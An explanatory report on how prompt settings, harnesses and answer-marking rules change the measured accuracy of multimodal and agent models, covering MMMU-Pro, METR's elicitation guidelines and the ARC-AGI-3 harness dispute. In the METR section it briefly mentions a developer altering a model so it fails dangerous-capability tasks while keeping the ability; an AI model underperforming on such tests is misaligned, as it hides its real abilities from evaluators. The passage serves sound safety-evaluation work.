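# Direct answers, step-by-step reasoning and worked examples: how prompt settings change the measured ability of multimodal models

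## What a score on a multimodal test depends on

A multimodal model is an AI model that accepts more than one kind of input. The most common kind takes text and images and replies in text. For example, a user can upload a photograph of a circuit diagram and ask which resistor carries the most current. Researchers test these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The result is usually an accuracy, the percentage of questions the model gets right. In this report, a "point" is a difference of one percentage point in accuracy.

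A benchmark fixes the questions, but the tester decides how to run the test. The tester may ask for the answer alone, tell the model to reason in writing first, or show it some solved questions before the real one. The tester also sets how long the reply may be, whether the model may use tools such as a calculator, and how many attempts it gets. These choices make up the *elicitation setting*, which is everything the tester controls that affects how a model shows what it can do. The same model can score several points higher in one setting than in another, which is sometimes enough to change which of two models ranks higher.

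### The MMMU-Pro benchmark

Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) published the exact prompts they used in *MMMU-Pro* and tested every model with more than one of them, which makes the benchmark a convenient example. They built it from an older benchmark, *MMMU* (2024), which holds about 11,500 questions with images from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects. Language models with no access to the images still answered some of these questions correctly, because the image was irrelevant or the answer options gave too much away. The researchers therefore gave the questions, without images, to four text-only models ten times each and removed every question that at least three of the four usually got right. From the remainder they drew 1,800 questions, 60 per subject. Human experts then raised the number of options from four to ten, with AI models proposing and screening the new ones,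 and dropped 70 questions that had little to do with their images, leaving 1,730.

Each question exists in three versions. For the vision-only version, annotators displayed the questions on a screen with varying backgrounds and fonts and took screenshots or photographs, so the model receives a picture and no separate question text. The table gives the accuracy of random guessing and of GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models in 2024.

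| Version | What the model receives | Random guessing | GPT-4o (May 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | Image, question text, usually four options | 24.9% | 64.7% |
| Ten options | Image, question text, usually ten options | 12.8% | 54.0% |
| Vision-only | One picture containing image, question and options | 12.4% | 49.7% |

The official overall score is the average of the ten-option and vision-only results, which for GPT-4o comes to about 51.9%.

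The best models have since come close to the benchmark's maximum score. On September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first with 90.64% in Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026), a public ranking that uses only the four-option version. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. The top fifteen models are within 3.2 points of each other, so a setting that raised some of their scores by a few points more than the rest would change the order at the top.

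### One question in four settings

Suppose a question comes with a bar chart of a company's revenue and costs, in millions, over four quarters. Revenue is 40, 50, 60 and 80, while costs are 30, 35, 45 and 62. To answer it, a model must find the highest profit margin (profit as a share of revenue).

In the *direct answer* setting, the model gets the question without examples and must give only the answer. With the instruction that Yue and colleagues used for this purpose, the whole prompt is:

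> (Image: the company's bar chart)
> What was the company's highest quarterly profit margin?
> (A) 22.5% (B) 25% (C) 30% (D) 33.3%
> Answer directly with the option letter from the given choices.

A plausible reply is the single letter "A", which is wrong. The fourth quarter has the largest profit, 18 million, and the widest gap between its bars, but the lowest margin of the four.

*Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting* instructs the model to write out intermediate reasoning before its answer. The reasoning text is the *rationale*. A prompt modelled on the MMMU-Pro one would run:

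> (Image: the company's bar chart)
> What was the company's highest quarterly profit margin?
> (A) 22.5% (B) 25% (C) 30% (D) 33.3%
> Think step by step before answering. On the last line, write "Answer:" and the letter you choose.

The model might now calculate the margins as 10/40 = 25%, 15/50 = 30%, 15/60 = 25% and 18/80 = 22.5%, identify 30% as the highest, and end with "Answer: C". The fixed last line is for *answer extraction*, which turns free text into an answer that software can mark.

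The tester can also place solved questions in the prompt ahead of the real one. These are *in-context examples*. They leave the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, as they were, and they affect only the reply to this prompt. A prompt with *k* examples is a *k*-shot prompt. This one is two-shot:

> (Image: bar chart of a café's monthly revenue and costs)
> What was the café's lowest monthly profit?
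> (A) €2,000 (B) €3,000 (C) €4,000 (D) €5,000
> Answer: B
>
> (Image: bar chart of student numbers in three faculties)
> What share of the students study law?
> (A) 10% (B) 12% (C) 15% (D) 30%
> Answer: C
>
> (Image: the company's bar chart)
> What was the company's highest quarterly profit margin?
> (A) 22.5% (B) 25% (C) 30% (D) 33.3%
> Answer:

The likely reply is again a bare letter, say "B", since that is the pattern the examples set. If the tester wants reasoning as well, each example can carry a rationale:

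> (Image: bar chart of a café's monthly revenue and costs)
> What was the café's lowest monthly profit?
> (A) €2,000 (B) €3,000 (C) €4,000 (D) €5,000
> In thousands of euros, profit was 12 − 9 = 3 in January, 14 − 9 = 5 in February and 15 − 11 = 4 in March. The lowest is 3. Answer: B
>
> (Image: bar chart of student numbers in three faculties)
> What share of the students study law?
> (A) 10% (B) 12% (C) 15% (D) 30%
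> The bars show 300 students in law, 500 in medicine and 1,200 in science, which makes 2,000. 300/2,000 = 15%. Answer: C
>
> (Image: the company's bar chart)
> What was the company's highest quarterly profit margin?
> (A) 22.5% (B) 25% (C) 30% (D) 33.3%

The prompt contains no instruction to reason, but a model that follows the pattern will work out the four margins in the same style and end with "Answer: C". The replies are invented, and a real model might get the direct question right but make a mistake when it reasons. Examples don't reliably help, either. *FEWMMBENCH* (Dogan, Kesen and colleagues, 2026) found that multimodal models tuned to follow instructions gained little from them or lost accuracy.

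### A short history of the settings

The settings come from work on text-only language models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, compared results with no examples, with one, and with as many as the prompt could hold, typically 10 to 100. In early 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang et al.) added hand-written rationales to the examples, and the largest models' accuracy more than doubled on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. "Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting" therefore originally meant giving examples with rationales. That spring, *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue et al.) brought few-shot testing to images with an early vision-language model that could read prompts that alternate pictures and text. The model was tested with 0, 4 and 32 examples. A month later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*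 (Kojima, Gu et al.) showed that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could draw out reasoning without examples. Developers have since trained *reasoning models* to reason before answering, whether or not the prompt asks for it. With these models, the wording of the prompt is only part of the setting. When Vals AI gave Claude Opus 4.5 the same CoT prompt in two tests, it scored 82.95% with its "thinking" mode on and 81.10% with it off.

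### Why "zero-shot" is ambiguous

Many papers report a "zero-shot" score, which by the definition in the GPT-3 paper means only that the prompt contains no solved examples. The prompt can still include an instruction to think step by step, so a zero-shot score may come from direct answers or from CoT prompting. In zero-shot experiments by Kojima and colleagues, one version of GPT-3 solved 10.4% of the GSM8K problems when it had to answer at once and 40.7% when it reasoned first.

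Current usage of "zero-shot" is also inconsistent. The *mmmu pro* documentation page for EvalScope, a software tool for running benchmarks, lists the test as "0-shot" and states that it uses CoT prompting. In *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?*, Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues (2025) treat "zero-shot" and "zero-shot-CoT" as separate methods, so their "zero-shot" label excludes the instruction to reason.

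"Zero-shot" has further meanings in work on images. In computer vision, zero-shot learning traditionally meant recognising categories of object absent from the training data. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced the image classifier CLIP, extended the term to whole datasets that the model had not trained on. The "zero-shot" prompts for Flamingo usually contained two examples with their text but without their images. Alayrac and colleagues explain that a single text example made the model copy its wording, and that finding a good written instruction would have required labelled data. Their reasons are sensible, but a reader who takes the label literally will misjudge what the model saw. "Direct answer" is the safer name when the model gets no examples and gives no reasoning.

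### What images add

A text question reaches the model as the tester typed it, but an image first passes through a vision encoder, a network that converts pixels into a series of numerical vectors called visual tokens. The model must extract the facts from these tokens before it can reason about them. In the chart question, it must read eight bar heights correctly. If it reads the third quarter's costs as 40 instead of 45, it will calculate a margin of 33.3% and answer D, even if its arithmetic is correct.

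Because the final letter does not show which step failed, Yue and colleagues examined 60 of GPT-4o's wrong answers in the vision-only version. They attributed 46% to reasoning errors, compared with 26% in the earlier analysis of MMMU, and most of the rest to faulty perception or missing knowledge. GPT-4o rarely had trouble reading the words in the picture, since its transcriptions of the questions were about 92% identical to the originals. Sixty answers from one 2024 model are a small sample, but they show that copying out a picture's text and understanding the picture are different abilities.

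A rationale can also misdescribe the image, and then every later step rests on the mistake. Yue and colleagues print two of GPT-4o's replies to a question about where the Sun might lie in a drawing of a planet's elliptical orbit. GPT-4o describes point C as the centre of the ellipse and point B as a focus in one reply, but in the other it describes C as a focus and B as off the long axis. At least one of these descriptions must be wrong, yet the steps that follow each are orderly, and they lead to different answers.

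Examples with images also take up more of a model's context window, the limited amount it can take in at once. A solved text question needs only a few lines. Flamingo used 64 visual tokens per image, so the images in 32 examples took up 2,048 tokens. Yue and colleagues trained some small models with 576 tokens per image, and at that size the images in 32 examples would need 18,432. Alayrac and colleagues warn that a model may perform poorly on prompts longer than those it was trained on.

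### Writing a score as accuracy(model, setting)

A score, then, belongs to a combination of model, questions, setting and marking rule. If the questions and the marking rule stay fixed, one can write

accuracy(model, setting) = 100 × (replies marked correct) / (questions asked).

An accuracy figure for GPT-4o is incomplete without the prompt setting. Even when the setting is given, two figures are comparable only if the questions and the marking are the same. Vals AI reports 64.01% on MMMU-Pro for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, about twelve points above the May version's official overall score. But Vals AI uses the four-option questions, on which the May version had already scored 64.7%, so the higher figure is not evidence of a better model.

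The marking rule can matter just as much. Kojima and colleagues asked a GPT-3 model yes-or-no questions from the StrategyQA test without letting it reason, and tried two phrases to lead it into its answer. Accuracy was 12.7% with one phrase and 54.3% with the other. Guessing would get about half right, so the lower figure can hardly measure what the model knew. Most likely, many of its replies were in a form that the marking software did not recognise as the right answer. The phrase is part of the prompt but serves only to make the answer easy to extract, so prompt settings and marking rules are not always clearly separate. Vals AI changed its extraction rule because some models wrapped their answers in formatting marks.

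Vals AI reports accuracy(model, CoT prompting) for every model. Yue and colleagues ran each model with both a direct prompt and a CoT prompt and reported the higher of accuracy(model, direct answer) and accuracy(model, CoT prompting). The CoT prompt generally did better, but two scores in their table may still come from different prompts. Suppose model A scores 60% with direct answers and 66% with CoT prompting, while model B scores 62% and 64%. B leads by two points with direct answers and A leads by two points with CoT prompting, so which model is better depends on the setting.

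## The same prompt for every model, or the best prompt for each

A tester must first decide whether to give every model the same prompt, word for word, or to give each model the prompt under which it does best. Testers have defended each method as the fair one, but the two measure different things.

### Fixed, average and best accuracy

Let S be the set of settings that the tester is willing to consider, say direct answers, CoT prompting and in-context examples. The tester can then report three figures for a model M:

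- *Fixed accuracy* is accuracy(M, s) for one setting s that the tester chose in advance.
- *Average accuracy* is the mean of accuracy(M, s) over all the settings in S.
- *Best accuracy* is the highest accuracy(M, s) that M reaches with any setting in S.

Fixed accuracy describes how the model performs for users, provided that s resembles how they prompt it. Average accuracy measures robustness, which matters when nobody can control how people will prompt the model. Best accuracy estimates what the model can do once someone has found how best to prompt it.

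The three figures can favour different models. Take two invented models, with accuracies in percent:

| | Direct answer | CoT prompting | In-context examples | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 72 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| Model B | 66 | 67 | 68 | 67 | 68 |
| Leader | B by 6 | A by 5 | B by 5 | B by 2 | A by 4 |

Based on the table, a company should choose B if its app needs only the answer letter within a second, and A if it can wait for the model to reason.

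The average depends heavily on which settings the tester includes in S. Without the direct answers, B loses its lead and both models average 67.5%. The average also doesn't show the spread, which matters to anyone who wants predictable behaviour. A's scores range over 12 points and B's over 2. Adding a setting to S can raise a model's best accuracy but never lower it, so a developer who tries fifty prompts has an advantage, partly due to luck, over one who tries three.

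The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the score a model gets in a given test and the score it could reach with better elicitation. In the example, a direct-answer test leaves a gap of at least 12 points for A and at least 2 for B. These are minimums because a fourth setting might raise the scores further.

### The case for identical prompts

The usual argument for giving every model the same prompt is that it controls for wording, which can change a score by itself. If two models receive different prompts, a difference in their scores could come from the models or from the wording.

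Giving every model the same prompt doesn't remove all the differences in how they answer. When asked for a direct answer, a reasoning model may still work through the problem at length first, while another model replies immediately. Even a single model can get different scores with the same prompt, as Claude Opus 4.5 did with its thinking mode on and off.

Another reason to use the same prompt for every model is reproducibility, since a laboratory repeating the test needs only one prompt from the appendix. But this is mainly an argument for publishing prompts, because a laboratory could also repeat a test that used a different prompt for each model if the tester published them all. A shared prompt also lets the tester run a new model as soon as it comes out, without deciding how much to tune the prompt for it.

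Unequal tuning effort is a more serious concern. If each developer tunes its own prompt, the ranking partly reflects how many engineers each could assign to the task. Even a single careful team can tune unequally. When the evaluation organisation METR compared agents built on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, it made most of its improvements on the GPT-4 agents and applied the same techniques to the others. METR warned that equal effort might have narrowed the difference between the two models.

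A shared prompt can also hide unequal effort. Whoever wrote it probably tried it on some model first. If that was model B, the prompt has been tuned for B but not for A. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites such a case from a test of command-line tasks. The *harness* is the software around the model that builds prompts, keeps or discards earlier context, runs tools and collects answers. In this test, the harness had been tuned around one model, and the score was lower when the testers paired it with another.

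### When equal wording is not equal opportunity

The argument against a shared prompt is that developers train their models with different instructions, answer formats and ways of handling long conversations. A shared prompt may closely match one model's training and differ sharply from another's. If so, the scores partly reflect how well the prompt matches each model's training.

A prompt can change a ranking only if it helps some models more than others. If CoT prompting added five points to every model's score, the order would be the same with or without it. When the gains differ, statisticians say there is an *interaction* between model and setting. The interaction is large in the invented example, where CoT prompting adds 12 points to A's score and 1 to B's.

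Zhang and colleagues tested for interactions in a controlled experiment with coding agents, models that carry out programming tasks over many steps. They ran three models that were close together on a public ranking, each with three harnesses, on the same 100 software-repair tasks, twice per combination. The minimal harness had no compression of earlier context, retries or checks. The improved one compressed the context, simplified the tool descriptions and retried after tool failures. The full one added self-checks, detection of repeated actions and a way to return to an earlier state. The last two columns below are calculated from their scores, which are in percent.

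| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 | 60.5 |

Each model ranks first with one of the harnesses. GPT-5.4 has the highest average and GLM-5.1 has the highest single score, so the two measures disagree for real models as they did in the invented example. Zhang and colleagues compared every pair of models across every pair of harnesses and found that the order reversed in six of nine comparisons.

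The six reversals are weaker evidence than they appear, because three of them depend on a lead of exactly half a point, which is one attempt out of the 200 behind each score. The effect of the harness is much clearer. Moving from the minimal to the full harness added between 8.5 and 13 points, while the best and worst models under any one harness were at most 5 points apart. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the harness caused 7.8 times as much variance as the model, but they had picked similar models and deliberately different harnesses. The ratio would be smaller with one very strong and one very weak model, and they don't claim that it holds elsewhere.

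So it is plausible that settings can favour one model over another, and some evidence supports this. The experiment doesn't show why GLM-5.1 gained most from the full harness, and a match with its training is only one possible reason.

A middle course between one prompt for all models and unlimited tuning is to try the same list of settings on each model, with the same practice questions and the same number of attempts, and then test each model with the setting that did best on those questions. Every model gets the same amount of tuning, though the final wording may differ between them. This takes more work than using one prompt for all, and the list of settings can still favour some models.

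### Why safety testers want the reachable score

If a test is meant to find out whether a model is dangerous, a low score caused by a poor prompt is a serious error. METR's 2024 guidelines for such tests aim for a score that represents what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, without requiring the tester to make all of those improvements first.

METR gave three reasons for actively trying to draw out a model's ability. After a model's weights are released or stolen, someone may train it further or build better tools for it. Even if the weights are secure, users of a popular model will try a great many prompts, and a tester can hardly set an upper limit on what they will find. Finally, a developer could alter a model so that it fails the test's tasks but keeps most of the underlying ability, and trying to draw out that ability makes this harder to do.

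The procedure uses two sets of tasks, one for development and one for the final test. The tester starts with basic elicitation: training in following instructions and using tools, room for step-by-step reasoning, access to a command line and some way to manage long tasks. If several versions of the model or harness exist, the tester uses the one that performs best. The next step is to read the remaining failures and sort them:

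- A *spurious* failure has an easy fix that would work on practically all tasks. For example, a bug may have cut off the instructions, or the model may have refused to take part. The tester repairs these failures even in the final test, or counts the run as a success.
- A *real* failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. The tester tries to reduce such failures on the development tasks, but lets them stand in the final test.
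- A *trade-off* has a fix that helps with some tasks and harms others. A model may check its work so carefully that it runs out of its allowance of text. The tester can patch these cases as if they were spurious, or work on them in development and then accept what remains.

Finally, the testers explain the failures in a report and state that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. The classification of failures also works for image questions. A failure is spurious if the marking software rejects a correct letter because the model put it in bold, but probably real if the model misreads the height of a bar on a clear chart.

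METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method. It had, however, made some measurements of how much elicitation adds, by running versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 195 tasks in programming, system administration, research and estimation. With the same simple harness, the raw version of GPT-4 completed about 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, completed about 30%. Adding better prompts and tools, and a second model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at each step, raised the figure to about 38%, but this gain was not statistically significant. Two ready-made agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model.

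The larger gain came from OpenAI's training, which changed the weights, something a tester who only writes prompts cannot do. METR tentatively concluded that extra effort does not easily transform a model that its developer has already trained competently as an agent. That was a reasonable reading of models from 2023, but in 2026 a change to the harness alone nearly tripled the score of a finished model.

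### The dispute over ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games from ARC Prize, a nonprofit. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and must discover both by acting. Scores depend on how many actions the model takes to complete each level, so they are not accuracies. For each completed level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the model used, and squares the result. A model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets (10/100)² = 1% for that level. ARC Prize then combines the levels, giving more weight to later ones.

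In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, ARC Prize gave every model the same short system prompt, which begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It supplied no tools and excluded special harnesses from the official ranking. It wanted to measure how well a model handles problems that nobody has prepared it for, like a person taking the test for the first time. If a harness had built-in strategies, the score would partly reflect its designers' intelligence. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

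ARC Prize also tested the alternative by hiring researchers to build general harnesses using three of the public games, then running the harnesses on the full public set. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one of these harnesses. On another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that progress with such harnesses on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

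This is good evidence against strategies written for particular games. It is much weaker evidence about general features, such as whether a model has access to its reasoning from the previous move, and that became the point of dispute.

#### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which surprised the company because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 29, 2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders attributed much of the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, so the model could no longer see its earliest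 moves.

Bigio and Sanders ran the games again with two features of OpenAI's own developer interface. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, *compaction*, summarises older context when space runs short. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. Bigio and Sanders estimate that the average human tester scored 48%.

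They also argued that the official harness tested the model in a condition its users don't meet. OpenAI trains its models with retained reasoning and uses both features in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. In effect, they were asking for a different fixed setting, closer to ordinary use.

The 38.3% is not comparable with the 7.8%, because ARC Prize ranks models on a different set of 55 games, the unpublished "semi-private" set. It is unclear which set is harder, because *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier and ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder. Comparing 13.3% with 38.3% avoids this problem because both figures come from the same games.

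#### ARC Prize's reply

ARC Prize replied that it used a standardised approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The two sides also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked features available in the one for Anthropic's Claude models. If it did, the test conditions were less equal than the shared prompt made them appear.

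According to Noqta, a technology blog, François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, would bar harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allow "general-purpose API settings available to all API users", with the settings and costs reported. (An API is the interface through which a developer's software sends requests to a model.) This distinction narrows the disagreement, and it allows both retained reasoning and compaction.

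#### Two scores for one model

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra later in the year, ARC Prize tested it both ways on the semi-private games. The *Standard harness* gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses the provider's own features for managing context, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six levels of *reasoning effort*, a control that sets roughly how much the model thinks before it answers:

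| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If the tester fixes the setting at the Standard harness with maximum effort, Astra scores 62.7%, compared with an average of 71.5% over all twelve settings and a best score of 99.9%. The table also shows that the effect of effort depends strongly on the harness. Changing the effort moves the score by up to 45 points on the Standard harness but by only about 3 on the Provider Adapter, so someone who tested effort levels on only one harness would reach the wrong conclusion about the other. The best run also cost less than the best run on the Standard harness, at $18,817 against $26,098.

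ARC Prize still believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games through the minimal interface, and it values having one procedure for all providers. But it now also measures how well a model performs with the features its provider designed for it, which it accepts is a separate question. It labels the two harnesses and reports their results separately.

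The harness labels matter because people repeat the scores without them. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, introduces the 99.9% score without naming the harness in the same sentence. News reports then compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had done this. The article gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

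#### The November results

In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives scores for three recent models:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
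| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

On the Standard harness, Fable leads Astra by almost 11 points. With each model on its best setting, Fable can at most tie Astra, which gets the maximum score. The gap between Astra and Gemini shrinks from 20.5 points to 2.5.

These results also help to test OpenAI's explanation that the old harness did not match the way its models were trained. Gemini gained about 48 points from its provider's features, more than Astra's 30. Strands Agents, which makes software for running agents, reports that its harness raised Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. If models from three developers all gain this much, a mismatch specific to OpenAI's models cannot fully explain the gains. A simpler explanation is that a long game is hard for any model that loses its earlier thoughts. The Standard harness would then put every model at a similar disadvantage,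 but affect some less than others, perhaps because they write better notes. Whether the ability to write good notes should count depends on what the benchmark is for.

ARC Prize wants humans and models to follow the same procedure, so that neither has extra information or context. But its human players could remember their own reasoning between moves. Discarding a model's reasoning treats all models equally but puts them at a disadvantage against the human baseline.

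The dispute is about fairness and has almost nothing to do with image understanding. People see these games as coloured grids on a screen, but the models receive each frame as text, and ARC Prize doesn't require a model to be multimodal. The sizes of the gains also don't carry over to a benchmark like MMMU-Pro, where the model answers each question in a single reply and has no earlier moves to keep track of.

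### Disclosing the harness

Zhang and colleagues propose that testers may choose their harness but must disclose it. They accept two designs for comparing models. In a *locked-harness* protocol, every model runs with the same specified harness, and the ranking holds only for that harness. In a *factorial* protocol, the tester runs several models with several harnesses and reports how much of the variation comes from each, along with the number of reversals. This requires at least two models and two harnesses.

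Each submission to a benchmark would also carry a *Harness Card* listing the computing environment and limits, the tools, what the model keeps in its context, the rules for retrying and stopping, the logs, the checks on answers, and the permissions. Zhang and colleagues had long agent tasks in mind, so most of these entries would be empty or trivial for a test made of single image questions. A card for such a test might give the exact prompt, the image resolution, the reasoning effort, the maximum reply length, any tools, the number of attempts and the rule for extracting answers.

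A ranking that claims to compare *models* should separate each model from its harness, because readers will credit the model with whatever the harness contributed. One objection is that this separation is artificial, since companies sell the two together. Zhang and colleagues agree as far as customers are concerned, because customers get the benefit of both.

Even with a complete and accurate card, a developer can still try many harnesses and publish only the most flattering one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure alone may not prevent this, while a locked harness would slow down improvements to the software. To address the problem, the card would at least have to include the settings the developer tried and rejected.

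## Asking for a direct answer and marking it

A direct-answer test has only three parts to disclose, and each can change the score: the instruction, the layout of the options, and the method of converting the reply into an option letter.

The tester adds an instruction such as "Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly" before or after the question. The options need labels (A, B, C or 1, 2, 3), a mark between each label and its text, and a separator between options. After sending the prompt and the image, the tester either reads the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters or lets the model write a reply and extracts the letter from it.

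Researchers often test this way for convenience. In *MMEVALPRO*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked for direct answers because short replies are easy to match without a second model to mark them. A model marker costs money, and its verdicts can change when the provider updates it. The researchers also tested text-only models for comparison, but showed them one solved example first because their replies varied in format. Only the multimodal models were therefore strictly in the direct-answer setting.

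The instruction to answer directly can itself also lower accuracy. The accuracy of GThinker, a multimodal reasoning model, fell sharply when testers told it not to reason.

### Reading the probabilities of the letters

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For the probability readout, the tester looks at the first token of the reply and compares only the option letters:

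predicted answer = the letter L in {A, B, C, D} with the highest P(L | image, prompt).

Comparing the probabilities of the option letters is fast, and every question gets an answer. But the tester needs access to the probabilities, which providers of hosted models may reveal only in part. For GPT-4o, OpenAI listed only the 20 most likely tokens. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning about fables, found that the option letters were consistently among them.

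The alternative is to let the model write. *Temperature* is the control for randomness, and at zero the model always writes the most probable token. If that token is an option letter, both readouts give the same answer. If the reply opens with another word, they can differ. Suppose a model sees the chart question from the first section, where C (30%) is correct, and assigns these invented probabilities to its first token:

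| First token | The | A | C | B | D | Any other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 55% | 18% | 12% | 6% | 1% | 8% |

The probability readout records A because A is the most probable letter. But if the model writes its reply, it begins with "The" and may continue to "The answer is C." Some of the 18% may not refer to option A, because "A" is also a word, as in "A possible answer could be C", an example from *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025).

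Such disagreements can reorder models. *Look at the Text* (2024) gives scores by both methods for four models on MMLU, a text-only exam in 57 subjects:

| Model | Letter probabilities | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 30.2% | 50.8% |

Gemma-7B ranks last when models are scored by letter probabilities and second when they are scored by their written answers. *My Answer is C* (2024) also found that scoring by letter probabilities is more sensitive to the prompt's format and favours particular options more strongly than scoring by written answers.

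Cappelletti and colleagues propose *prefilling* as a remedy. The tester writes the first words of the model's reply, for example "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", and reads the letter probabilities at the next token. They tried this on eight models and 14 text-only benchmarks. The average gain ranged from 1.8 points for Ministral-8B to 25.9 for Gemma-2-9B. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy rose from 31.8% to 98.3%. The 31.8% score must have depended mostly on how the model opens its replies, since its knowledge of science was the same in both runs.

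These experiments used text-only models, but multimodal models also write token by token, so the same faults can occur. With a reasoning model, the first token belongs to the reasoning, so the probability readout makes little sense until the reasoning is over.

### Extracting the answer from written text

#### Pattern matching

*Pattern matching*, in which software searches for fixed forms of words, is the least compute-intensive way to find the letter in a reply. The rules in *LEMON* (2026), a test on instructional videos, recognise replies such as "A", "(A)", "Answer: A" and "After, the correct answer is D." They fail on a free-form reply that opens with "I think", so GPT-4o is used to identify the choice.

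Testers disagree about what to do when a reply contains several letters. *EffGen* (2026) takes the first letter in the final answer, while *ABCD* (2026) takes the last match of each pattern. A simple rule of either kind makes mistakes:

| Reply | First letter | Last letter |
|---|---|---|
| "B looks tempting, but the answer is C." | B | C |
| "The answer is C, not B." | C | B |

*ABCD* reduces the problem by searching for "answer is" before trying anything looser. It also describes a looser rule from the standard marking code for MMLU-Pro, a ten-option successor to MMLU. If the stricter patterns fail, the code takes the last standalone letter from A to J as the answer. This can be the pronoun "I", so the code records a reply that ends "I cannot tell" as option I.

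Small errors in the patterns used to extract answers are easy to miss. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) prints its patterns, and the first matches the word "answer", then a colon or space, then a single letter in upper or lower case. In "The answer is C", it matches the "i" of "is" instead of the "C". The error would rarely matter in this study, because the study also sends every reply to a model and uses the pattern's result only if the model gives none.

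Standard evaluation packages also mark answers differently. According to *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025), the widely used package HELM compares the whole reply with the right answer, ignoring capitals, spaces, punctuation and articles. "The answer is C" therefore does not match "C", although a search for "answer is" would find the C.

For questions without answer options, some testers check whether the reply contains the right answer anywhere. *MemLens* (2026), a test of multimodal memory, warns that this inflates scores when the reply includes reasoning. In the chart question, a rationale that correctly works out all four margins contains "30%" even if its final answer is wrong.

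#### Model judges

A second model can read the reply instead. An *extractor* is given the question and the reply, and names the chosen option. A *judge* is also given the right answer, and decides whether the reply matches it. Both can handle wording that pattern matching would miss. *Faithful GRPO* (2026) used a small judge with 4 billion parameters, then had GPT-5 mark all the replies again. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.997. The small judge was therefore as good as GPT-5 for this purpose, although two models can share the same mistakes. The technical report for the language model *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) used a stronger check. It compared both pattern matching and a judge with 1,200 human markings, and the developers chose the judge.

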